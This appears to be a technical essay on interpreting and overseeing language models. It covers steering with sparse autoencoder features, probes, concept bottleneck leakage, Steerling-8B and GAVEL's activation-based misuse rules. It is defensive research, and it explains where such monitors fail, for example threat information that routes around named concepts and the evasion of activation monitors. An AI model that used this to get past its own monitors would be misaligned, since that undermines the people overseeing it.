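| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.32 (1.01) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.30 (0.75) |
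| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.25 (0.98) |

All but one of the averages lie between 0.25 and 0.33, so the side effects together were three to four times as large as the intended effect. This somewhat overstates the problem, because the total covers seven to nine values and counts a shift from active to passive twice. The average side effect on a single value was still roughly a third to a half of the intended effect. A few features were much more selective, as the best scores show.

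The probes don't seem to be the cause. On ordinary sentences, each one predicted its own concept well and the other concepts no better than chance.

### Separate directions with shared effects

Mueller and colleagues then steered two features at once. The combined effect on a concept was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, and these sums explained 93% to 100% of the variation in the results. They conclude that the features act on separate subspaces (sets of directions in activation space), even though each feature affects several concepts.

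Suppose a layer has two activations and two features with perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Later layers compute "science" as the first activation plus half the second, and "positive" as the second plus half the first.

| Amount added | Change in "science" | Change in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 along the first feature | 2 | 1 |
| 2 along the second feature | 1 | 2 |
| 2 along both | 3 | 3 |

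Changing either of the two features affects more than one concept, even though the features have nothing in common and their effects add exactly. The overlap is in how the later layers use the activations, so comparing the features' directions would not reveal it.

Additive effects are weaker evidence for the first half of the conclusion, because the later layers in this example only compute weighted sums, so the effects would add up even if the two directions overlapped. Additivity does make the effect of combined changes predictable. To increase "science" without increasing "positive", someone could add 2 along the first feature and subtract 1 along the second, which changes "science" by 1.5 and "positive" by 0. A combination of features might therefore give selective control where no single feature does.

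The study covers only four concepts, each with a few fixed values, in sentences much more uniform than ordinary text. Mueller and colleagues present it as a way to find out why steering fails, and leave the question of how often it fails to larger benchmarks. They steered one feature per concept, although their results suggest that each concept needs about ten. They measured the effect with probes instead of reading what the model wrote.

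### Features that detect and features that produce

Mueller and colleagues chose features by their effect because earlier work had found that the features that best detect a concept are often poor at controlling it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguished input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which affect what the model produces, and scored each feature for both roles.

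Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction most directly promotes. For the input score, Arad and colleagues took up to 100 sentences in which the feature fired strongly and counted how often the token that activated it most was one of the 20. For the output score, they sharply amplified the feature while the model read the neutral opening "In my experience,". They then measured how much more likely the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens became as the next word.

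One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Turning it up moderately did nothing, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word were "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

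Across 6,800 features from two sizes of Gemma 2, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the model, and those with high output scores were mostly in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both, but they could still be useful for detection because the input score is high only for features tied to particular tokens. A feature that responded to threats in any wording could score badly and still be a good detector.

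Choosing features by output score improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark that combines how well the text expresses the concept, how fluently it reads and how well it follows instructions. At layer 20, the best filtered features scored 0.546, about 1.9 times the 0.293 that Arad and colleagues got without filtering. At layer 31, the best filtered features scored 0.470, about 1.2 times the unfiltered score of 0.387. The paper describes a twofold to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the benchmark's published results for sparse autoencoders. Asking for the concept in the prompt, without steering, scored about 1.07.

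*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour steers a model less well than the dictionary allows. It suggests adding split features, because features whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about equally well.

### Which of a probe's features affect the answer

A probe raises the same problem, since the features it draws on may not be the ones the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to be deceptive when judging factual statements "True" or "False". The probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

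They ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's. They also ranked them by how much a small change in each feature shifted the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features, though this was far more than chance.

The researchers then removed features by subtracting what each one added to the activations. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals hadn't simply broken it. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was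 smaller. Removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

Alignment with the probe was a poor guide partly because it doesn't account for how strongly a feature activates. A feature's contribution to the probe's total is its activation times its alignment. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 4 contributes 1.2. The table compares groups of 16 features chosen in different ways, with results averaged over five samples of statements.

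| How the features were chosen | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe, including activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe only | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Model's sensitivity only | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, hardly more than removing the best 16 features. The model therefore uses the probe's direction, despite the paper's title. But the probe's weights alone are not enough to identify the important features.

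The changes didn't make the model honest. In one sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Counting only changed answers could have made a bias towards "False" look like control over deception. Tiwari and colleagues studied one model, one layer, one dictionary and one main task, so the percentages may not hold for threats.

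Their result is compatible with the suggestion that features resembling a probe's direction steer well. A feature that rarely fires contributes little, so removing it changes little, but turning it up can still push the model along that direction. Steering upwards can therefore show that a feature is able to produce an effect, but removal is needed to test whether the model currently depends on it.

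### When the mapping does the work

Intervening on a model gives stronger evidence than reading its activations, but a flexible enough method can make almost any intervention succeed. The dispute concerns tests of whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose someone thinks a model adds two-digit numbers by recording whether to carry a one. They run it on 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and on 18 + 11, which doesn't. They then copy the supposed carry value from the second run into the first. If they have found the right value, the answer should change from 91 to 81.

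The carry may not be stored in a single neuron, so researchers first train a reversible function, called a mapping, that rewrites the activations as a new list in which one entry holds the carry. They swap that entry and convert the list back. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, often just rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proved that if any reversible function is allowed, the test is uninformative because, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task.

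Two of the assumptions explain why. One is that the network never gives two inputs identical activations, which lets the mapping identify the input and compute what the algorithm would do with it. The other is that every possible output has some activations that produce it, which lets the mapping supply the ones that give the algorithm's answer. The mapping itself therefore performs the computation attributed to the network.

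Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their proposed algorithm records the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear mapping, swapping that record worked perfectly in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear mappings came close to perfect only in a fully trained model. The nonlinear mapping also failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in its training.

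Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the proof but draw a different lesson. They would say that a network implements an algorithm even under a very complicated mapping, because the mapping gives someone control over the network. But they don't think every such mapping explains what the network does. An explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, if a child has grasped "same" and "different" using shapes and faces, we should expect the child to manage with arrows too. Predicting behaviour on new inputs requires restricting the mappings to those that fit how the network works. They consider it reasonable in some cases to allow only linear mappings, but expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task.

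The failure on new names supports them, since it exposed a flaw in a mapping that had passed every test on familiar names. In response, the rule's author can repeat any steering test on threats unlike those used to find the feature.

Requiring the mapping to be linear isn't enough, however. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained linear mappings that were nearly pure rotations on Pythia-1B and found a "feature" through which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, so we wouldn't expect the model to follow one.

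Swapping a component between inputs can change the output through a route the model never uses, if the component's direction combines one that only detects a concept with one that only controls the output. Suppose the first of two activations is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman" and has no effect on the verb. The second controls the verb and is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Both words take singular verbs, so "man" gives (−2, −1) and "woman" gives (2, −1). Copying the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from "woman" to "man" adds (2, 2) and produces (0, 1), so the verb becomes plural. The swap has turned a difference in gender into a change in the activation that controls the verb.

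The same method seemed to find the carry value in Llama-3.1-8B. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions it had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model evidently didn't rely on them, unless another part compensated for the loss. Sutter, Yao and colleagues speculate that a sparse autoencoder could merge two unrelated directions in the same way. But its features are less prone to this problem than a mapping trained to pass the test, because nobody fits them to the concept in advance.

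### What an alert and a suppression rule each need

A feature used for alerts needs to detect its concept reliably, so it should be tested for precision and recall on new examples that include near misses and contain the concept at a realistic rate. A feature can pass these tests without having any effect on the model. Arad and colleagues' input features may therefore be good candidates for alerts, and low steering selectivity is no reason to reject one.

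A rule that suppresses a concept must leave other concepts unchanged, and good detection alone doesn't ensure that. In the earlier example, feature C's false alarms on 210 angry complaints would only give a human reviewer more to read. If the rule instead sets C to zero whenever C fires, it may also alter those 210 legitimate letters.

Most of the results above come from turning features up, and turning them down can have different effects, so researchers should test suppression directly. They should turn the feature down on requests that would otherwise lead the model to make threats, and count how many threats remain. If the concept has split into ten features, the other nine may still produce threats as before when one is switched off. Researchers should also run the same intervention on complaints, warnings, fiction and unrelated work, and compare the results with those from removing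 the same number of random features.

How many side effects are acceptable depends on how often the feature is suppressed. Suppressing a feature might be tolerable despite the side effects if a separate, accurate detector triggers the suppression only for likely threats. Suppressing it permanently would impose those side effects on every conversation.

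## Building human concepts into the model: concept bottlenecks

If no unit in a model matches the concept of a threat, the rule's author can ask the developer to train the model to have one. The best-known way is to build a concept bottleneck model, which scores each concept on a list people have named in advance and makes its predictions from those scores. The author then knows which score should represent which concept. But each score still needs testing, because training can make it carry other information too.

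### From input to concepts to answer

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model in two parts. The first part, *g*, turns an input *x* into one score for each concept. The second part, *f*, predicts the answer from those scores alone:

*x* → *g*(*x*) = concept scores → *f*(concept scores) = answer

The main example is identifying a bird's species from a photograph, out of 200 possible species. The concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the bird has black wings. Each training photograph needs a label for its species and for every attribute.

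Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, *g* learns to predict attributes from photographs, while *f* separately learns to predict species from the true attributes. In sequential training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from the scores that *g* produces. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimize a combined loss:

loss = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

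With a small λ, joint training can accept worse concept scores in exchange for better answers.

Because the answer depends only on the scores, a person can correct a mistaken concept by hand. If the model scores "black wings" at 0.3 for a bird with black wings, someone can change the score to 1 and use *f* to predict the species again. *Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer* (2023) repeated the bird task with a standard bottleneck, which identified 80.04% of the birds correctly. Correcting concepts raised this to 89.41%. With an extra layer that learns how concepts interact, accuracy after correction reached 95.74%.

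Koh and colleagues corrected an attribute only if it was visible in the photograph. They still consider their results optimistic, because they assumed that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species share the same ones. A large gain required correcting several groups of attributes, though they chose the groups at random and many of the corrections were probably irrelevant. Corrections helped most after independent training, the only method that trains *f* on true concept values.

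### How a concept score can carry the answer

A concept score leaks when it carries information about something other than the concept it is named after. Suppose a model's bottleneck has a single concept, "striped breast", and the model has to distinguish species A from species B. Half the birds of each species are striped, so a prediction based only on the true concept would be right 50% of the time.

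The concept predictor adds up evidence of stripes in the photograph and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, as a linear probe does. Something about species B's plumage happens to raise the total by 1.

| Bird | Total | Graded score | Rounded to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstriped, species A | −2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Unstriped, species B | −1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Striped, species A | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
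| Striped, species B | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept predictor makes no mistakes about stripes. But scores of 0.12 and 0.73 always mean species A, and scores of 0.27 and 0.88 always mean species B. If *f* learns from these scores, it can identify every bird correctly, and anyone reading the explanation would think it had done so from the stripes.

Leakage can also mean that correcting a concept turns a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose an unstriped bird of species B has a score of 0.27, and someone changes it to the true value, 0. If *f* classifies by the nearest score it was trained on, which is 0.12, its answer changes from B to A.

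In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) ran a very similar experiment with four clusters of artificial points. Their second stage, which used the three nearest training examples, got 85.6% of the answers right from a concept that was useless for predicting them.

Concept scores can carry extra information about the answer even when they aren't trained to. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) found this leakage after joint training, which rewards *g* for passing on anything that helps *f*. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) also found it after sequential training, where *g* learns only the concepts. In one of their tests, a model used two concepts, "4" and "5", to judge whether handwritten digits were odd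 or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", but the model was right about 69% of the time, according to Lockhart and colleagues.

### Accuracy above what the true concepts allow

These examples suggest a way to measure leakage:

leakage = accuracy using predicted concepts − accuracy using true concepts

For the striped birds, this gives 100% − 50%, or 50 percentage points. If *f* can only divide the scores at a single cutoff, it gets at most three of the four groups right, and the measured leakage falls to 25 points. A simple second stage therefore limits how much leaked information the model can use, but doesn't remove that information.

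In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) extend the measure to a list of concepts. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. They then train one linear classifier on the true values of the first concept and another on its predicted values, and repeat this for the first two concepts, the first three, and so on. At each step they record how far the F1 score from predicted values exceeds the F1 score from true values, counting negative differences as zero. Finally, they divide the average difference by the largest possible average, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

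For example, suppose the F1 scores for one, two and three concepts are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 with true values and 0.7, 0.7 and 0.85 with predicted values. The gains from using predicted values are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, since the drop in the third score counts as 0, and they average 0.1. The scores with true values average 0.67, so the largest possible average gain is 0.33 and the leakage score is 0.1 ÷ 0.33, or 0.3.

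A linear classifier would miss part of the leakage in the stripes example. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) avoids this by defining leakage through mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks if its score has more mutual information with the answer than its true value does. In the stripes example, the true concept has 0 bits of mutual information with the species, while the score has 1 bit, which is enough to determine the species. In real models, researchers can only estimate mutual information.

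### Binary and graded concept values

The table gives the accuracies that Lockhart and colleagues measured on their version of the digit test, which uses the concepts "3" and "4". Rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 removes the leak completely in this test. Lockhart and colleagues conclude that leakage comes solely from graded values and that rounding prevents it. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious and suggest that it may persist whatever form the concept values take.

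| Test | Allowed by true concepts | Graded values | Binary values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters, concept unrelated to the answer | 0.50 | 0.856 | 0.495 |
| Concept absent from every example | 0.50 | 0.981 | 0.474 |
| Odd or even, with no 3s or 4s in the data | 0.50 | 0.673 | 0.505 |
| Odd or even, with all ten digits | about 0.60 | 0.642 | 0.596 |

In the last row, the concepts "3" and "4" determine the answer for about a fifth of the digits, and guessing gets half of the rest right, which gives an accuracy of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Graded values clearly leaked more than binary values, since they exceeded the allowed accuracy in all four tests while binary values stayed close to it.

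But these tests used at most a few concepts, and errors in binary values can still leak information. Suppose the stripe predictor wrongly marks a fifth of the unstriped birds of species B as striped and makes no other mistakes. It is still 95% accurate, but it marks 60% of species B and 50% of species A as striped, so a bird marked as striped has a 55% chance of being species B. If a bottleneck had 100 concepts with similar errors, all independent, counting the "yes" values would identify the species about 84% of the time. Rounding therefore prevents the main kind of leakage, but Mahinpei and colleagues are right that it doesn't guarantee that nothing leaks.

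Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a test in which the concept could not be determined for any example with one of the two answers, so doubt about the concept was a good clue to the answer. Graded values scored 0.997 and binary values 0.519. As a compromise, they ran the concept predictor repeatedly with random neurons switched off, rounded each result and averaged them. This method scored 0.952 on the uncertainty test and stayed at chance, 0.497, on the four clusters. In another test with milder ambiguity, it scored only 0.595.

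A rule about threats may not need a compromise between graded and rounded scores. The alarm can use the graded score, so that reviewers see borderline cases, while the rest of the model receives only the rounded value.

### Concept labels from vision-language models

Having experts label every concept is expensive, so several newer methods get the labels from vision-language models, which process both images and text. Some use the model to measure how closely an image matches a written description of the concept. Others ask the model whether the concept is present.

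Debole and colleagues tested three such methods on three datasets that already had expert labels, using the experts' list of concepts. The vision-language models' labels sometimes differed considerably from the experts' labels. Many of the resulting bottlenecks still predicted the right answer from poor concepts. For instance, a classifier of celebrity photographs might detect a necktie that isn't there and use it to predict correctly that the person is a man.

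Concept accuracy was also only weakly related to the other measures of quality, which included leakage. A developer who uses a language model to label threats should therefore check its labels against human labels on a sample that includes near misses, such as complaints and fiction. The developer can't tell from the finished model's accuracy on its main task whether the labels were sound.

### The case for some leakage

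Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary, because lists of concepts are rarely complete. A model can't reliably recognize reptiles from a list that leaves out scales. If its answer can depend only on the listed concepts, it has to ignore useful evidence in the image.

To measure the loss of accuracy, Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on the bird task with 22 of the 112 attributes. An independently trained bottleneck with little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model, which also passed 500 unlabelled activations to its second part, identified 73.3%. The two models predicted the 22 attributes almost equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.939 and 0.937.

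The paper calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the concept list leaves out, and if each listed concept stays separately identifiable, so that someone can change it without affecting the rest. Several leaky models failed the second condition, and correcting their concepts hardly improved their answers.

Adding a term to the training loss fixed this. The term is the error in the model's answer when all the listed concepts are set to their true values. The second part then always receives a concept's true value in the same place, and the extra activations only need to supply what is missing. Espinosa Zarlenga also tried this on an ordinary network that was not trained to predict concept labels, overwriting 22 of its neurons with the true values during training. The neurons learned to predict the attributes, with an average AUROC of 0.81.

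As evidence that the hybrid model still uses concepts sensibly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the hybrid and in the independent bottleneck. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, but only 2.01 were without the extra loss term. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different starting points shared an average of 4.45.

That comparison leaves out the combined effect of the smaller weights. If five concepts each add 1 to a species' score and 500 unlabelled activations each add 0.02, the activations contribute 10 in total and the concepts only 5, but looking at the largest weights wouldn't reveal this.

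The argument is convincing if the main goal is accurate answers and a way to correct them. But a rule about threats depends more on the second condition than the first. Unlabelled activations do the rule little harm if they carry information about grammar or geography, but a threat that reaches the output through them may never trigger the rule.

### Steerling-8B

A language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a built-in layer of concepts. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company built the concept list by having another language model tag 44 million short passages. It grouped about 14 million distinct tags into some 33,600 concepts, then added about 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and eight related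 to alignment. A classifier then labelled the training text. Nearly all the concepts describe what a passage is about, so the list may have no suitable concept for a rule about what the model itself is doing.

The concept module comes after the model's last ordinary layer, just before it predicts a token. It divides the final activations *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *e*

Here *k* combines the 33,732 known concepts. Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1, which multiplies a direction the model has learned for that concept. *u* does the same for about 100,000 concepts that the model discovers without labels, and *e* is the remainder. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design with no remainder. When Guide Labs later trained a smaller model without one, its performance fell sharply, so the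 released model keeps the remainder.

The labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not where. Training therefore combines the activations *p* for all the passage's tokens into one probability:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.64. One strong activation is enough to make the result high, so a rule should be applied to whole passages rather than require the concept to be active on every token of a threat.

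To limit leakage, Guide Labs initially replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labels, as in independent training. It reduced use of the labels to half the time during the main training run and to zero during a shorter final run. In a small-scale test, reducing it to zero during the main run damaged the concepts. A language model rated how well the words each concept promoted matched the concept's name, and the average was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the labels stayed in use half the time. Guide Labs also added a loss term that discourages *u* from duplicating the known concepts, but it detects only linear correlations.

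### What the company's figures measure

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token passes through the concept module, and that the model detects known concepts with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 96.2%. The later paper gives the first figure as 87.6%. The company calculates it from the amounts that *k*, *u* and *e* add to a token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability:

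share = (|amount from *k*| + |amount from *u*|) ÷ (|amount from *k*| + |amount from *u*| + |amount from *e*|)

The concepts without labels count towards this share. If *k* adds 0.5, *u* adds 3.7 and *e* adds 0.8, the share is 84%, but the named concepts account for only 10%. Because the formula ignores signs, contributions that cancel also count in full. If *k* adds 5, *u* adds −5 and *e* adds 1, the share is 91%, even though *k* and *u* sum to zero. The published average therefore doesn't show how much of a prediction the named concepts explain.

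Guide Labs measures detection AUC against labels from its own annotation system, so a high score shows only that the model reproduces those labels. A language model gave the classifier's labels on new passages an average relevance rating of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. People who saw the words most associated with each of 34 concepts rated the company's concept names at 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people at 3.50. But the classifier can still apply a good name to the wrong passages.

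The design somewhat reduces performance. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven standard benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, average between 48.2 and 67.3. All seven models are far weaker than today's leading models. An overseer can't add the module to an existing model and keep the same guarantees, because Guide Labs trained the module together with the rest of the network.

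### Do exact contributions make the concepts real?

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to fit labels could make a model appear interpretable even though the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

The module's linear design answers part of this objection. The contribution of a concept to a token's logit is

contribution = activation × (concept's direction · token's output weights)

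If the activation is 0.5 and the product in brackets is 4, the concept adds exactly 2 to the logit. Setting the activation to zero, with everything else fixed, removes that 2. So at this last step, a concept with a nonzero contribution has a causal effect, and we can calculate its size without running an experiment, which an ordinary probe does not let us do.

But the sum would be exact whatever the activations meant, because the remainder is defined as *h* − *k* − *u*, so *k*, *u* and the remainder always add up to *h*. For example, if *h* = (3, 1), *k* is chosen at random as (1, 5) and *u* is zero, then the remainder is (2, −4) and the contributions to every logit still add up exactly. Someone who changes a concept also has to hold the remainder fixed, since recalculating it would cancel the change.

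Guide Labs acknowledges that exact contributions don't rule out leakage either. If a concept named "sports" also carries information about gender, the model will compute the concept's effect on the output correctly, but the name will be incomplete. Exact contributions therefore largely resolve the part of the objection about causal effect for the final step, but not the part about labels that only look right.

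The module is further limited because it divides up *h* after all the earlier layers have run, so it accounts only for the choice of tokens. For example, a model's middle layers could determine that it will make a threat, but when it writes "Pay by Friday", the largest contributions might come from concepts for payments and dates.

Guide Labs' steering tests give some evidence about those earlier layers. Researchers added a concept's direction to several of them and had a language model rate the resulting text. After the main training run, the concept came through more strongly with steering than when they asked for it in the prompt (1.07 versus 0.91 out of 2), but the writing was much worse (0.97 versus 1.59). Some of the less common concepts failed altogether, and roughly a third never became active however strongly the researchers added their directions.

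The company then trained the model to activate a concept whenever the concept's direction was added, and to favour words associated with it. The steering scores rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. This training makes the model easier to control, but the higher scores are weak evidence that the concepts are labelled accurately, because the training rewarded the same response that the test measures.

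A more direct check would be to train a probe for threats on *u* + *e*, the part of the activations outside the named concepts. If the probe works well on new examples, information about threats also reaches the output by a route that a rule on the named concept doesn't cover. Ismail and colleagues found that probes on the concept representation did better than probes on the residual. That is encouraging, but if the scores were, say, 0.95 and 0.85, a great deal of the information would still be available outside the named concepts. The named concept also needs the same tests of precision, recall and side effects as a feature found after training.

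### Bottleneck concepts and unsupervised features

A bottleneck can also start from features that nobody chose. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) takes the features of a sparse autoencoder, names them automatically and trains a classifier on them. In one test, the classifier had to distinguish land birds from water birds after training only on photographs of birds in their usual surroundings. It used five features for each class and was 82.8% accurate. The researchers could read the names, sort the features into those about birds and those about something else, and remove either group. Debole and colleagues point out that nobody can specify the vocabulary in advance, so it may lack a concept that a rule depends on.

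*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (December 2025) offers a way to compare the concepts in bottlenecks with those in sparse autoencoders. Both methods learn a set of directions in activation space, and adding these directions in any non-negative amounts produces a region called a cone. The paper evaluates a sparse autoencoder by how well its cone contains the concept directions of a bottleneck trained with human labels.

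In two dimensions, features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce a cone that covers the upper right quarter of the plane. A threat direction of (0.6, 0.8) lies inside the cone because it equals 0.6 times the first feature plus 0.8 times the second. If the threat direction is (0.6, −0.8) instead, it lies outside, and the closest direction in the cone has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with it.

Containment is weaker than having a matching feature. In the first case, the two features reproduce the threat direction only in combination. Containment can also become trivial. For example, the cone of three features spaced 120 degrees apart covers the whole plane and so contains every possible concept. A useful comparison must therefore limit how many features may combine. The paper reports the best agreement with bottleneck concepts at intermediate levels of sparsity and dictionary size. Klotz and colleagues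 similarly recommended dictionaries of moderate size after comparing features with human annotations.

The bottleneck's directions are an imperfect standard for judging a dictionary. If its "threat" direction also encodes anger, a dictionary with separate features for threats and anger could score worse than one that mixes them. Researchers should measure the bottleneck's leakage before using it this way.

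## Writing an oversight rule over internal concepts

Once a rule writer has a detector for each concept, whether they found it in the model or trained it in, they have to decide which combinations of concepts should trigger an action. The rule "Alert if the model is threatening the user" may need only one concept. A rule against scams needs several, because most of what a scammer writes, such as a request for payment or a mention of taxes, also appears in honest messages.

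*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for writing such rules. The idea comes from computer security, where defenders share rules for recognizing attacks so that one organization can use or adapt another's rules.

### GAVEL's 23 concepts and nine rules

GAVEL's concepts, which Rozenfeld and colleagues call cognitive elements, are more specific than "crime" but more general than a particular phrase. Seven are instructions to the user, such as "click a link" or "send money". Three are tasks, such as creating content. Six are behaviours, such as threatening or posing as a human, and seven are topics, such as taxation.

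For each element, GPT-4.1 wrote 300 short texts, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me." The researchers asked the model they wanted to monitor, usually Mistral-7B, to think about the element while revising each text, and recorded its activations as it wrote. This produced more accurate detectors than feeding the model the texts. The researchers then trained a small neural network to estimate the probability of every element from five tokens at a time. Its accuracy depended heavily on the type of activation it read. With one type, GAVEL detected all the conversations containing racist content, but with another type from the same layers it detected only 31%.

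An element counts as present once its probability passes a threshold anywhere in the conversation. Rules can combine elements with AND, OR and NOT, although none of the paper's nine rules uses NOT.

| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Phishing | create content AND (tell user to click OR ask user for information OR personal information) |
| Database attack | write a database query AND incorrect query syntax |
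| Reinforcing delusions | conspiratorial AND (engage emotionally OR pose as human OR sycophantic) |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | create content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threaten OR hate speech) |
| Racist content | create content AND ethnoracial identity AND (threaten OR hate speech) |
| Election propaganda | create content AND electoral politics |
| Tax scam | threaten AND taxation |
| Romance scam | engage emotionally AND (any instruction to the user OR payment tools) AND (build trust OR pose as human) |
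| Shopping scam | personal information AND payment tools AND any instruction to the user |

When a rule fires, the system can stop the model, replace its answer with a prepared one, or steer its activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only whether the rules fired correctly. The person who writes a rule can change it without retraining, as long as the elements it needs already exist. A reviewer can see which elements set off an alert and at which tokens.

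### The tax-scam rule

Suppose a model posing as a tax official tells someone that they owe back taxes, asks for their identity number, and then warns that the police are on their way. The taxation element is present from the first message, but the rule fires only when the model makes the threat about the police. In one excerpt that Rozenfeld and colleagues show, the network detects taxation, personal information and an attempt to build trust, but no threat, so the rule would not fire on that excerpt alone.

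Either element would make a poor rule by itself. "Taxation" would flag everyone who asks for help with a tax return, and "threaten" would flag many threats that have nothing to do with tax scams.

The rule caught 86% of the English tax scams in the test, the lowest share of the nine rules, and flagged no more than 2% of harmless conversations on related subjects. Some scams, such as those that promise a refund, may not contain a threat. The training labels could also be partly responsible, because each text had only one label, so a threat about unpaid taxes in the "threaten" set would have taught the network that taxation was absent. The network still learned to detect overlapping elements, and 54% of the conversations the researchers analysed had several elements active on the same token. The rule also caught 97% of the scams in Spanish and 98% in Mandarin, even though the training texts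 were in English, so the 86% probably depends partly on the particular English conversations.

The rule requires both elements but doesn't require the threat to be about taxes. If a model writes a villain's threats for a short story and later answers the same user's question about tax deductions, the rule may fire. Checking only the last few hundred tokens would prevent some of these false alarms but would miss scams that mention taxes early and make the threat much later.

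### How GAVEL performed

For each kind of misuse, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 conversations that broke the rule and 500 related ones that didn't. The researchers used 50 of the 150 to set thresholds. For racism, for example, the harmless conversations included questions about the history of ethnic groups. Because GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, real conversations may be harder to classify. People can also evade monitors of this kind.

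The average AUC was 0.99 for GAVEL and 0.97 for a classifier trained to recognize the nine kinds of misuse directly from activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues gave each rule a graded score by taking the geometric mean of its elements' probabilities. If "threaten" has a probability of 0.9 and "taxation" 0.4, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. They chose this mean so that one missing element would lower the score sharply, but the effect weakens as rules get longer, so longer rules need higher thresholds. With one element at 0.05 and the rest at 0.95, a two-element rule scores 0.22 and a five-element rule scores 0.53.

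At the chosen thresholds, GAVEL flagged less than 1% of the related harmless conversations on average, and the classifier flagged 7%. Over half of the classifier's average came from phishing, where it flagged 35%. GAVEL's rates varied between experiments, and in one comparison its rate for shopping scams was 14%.

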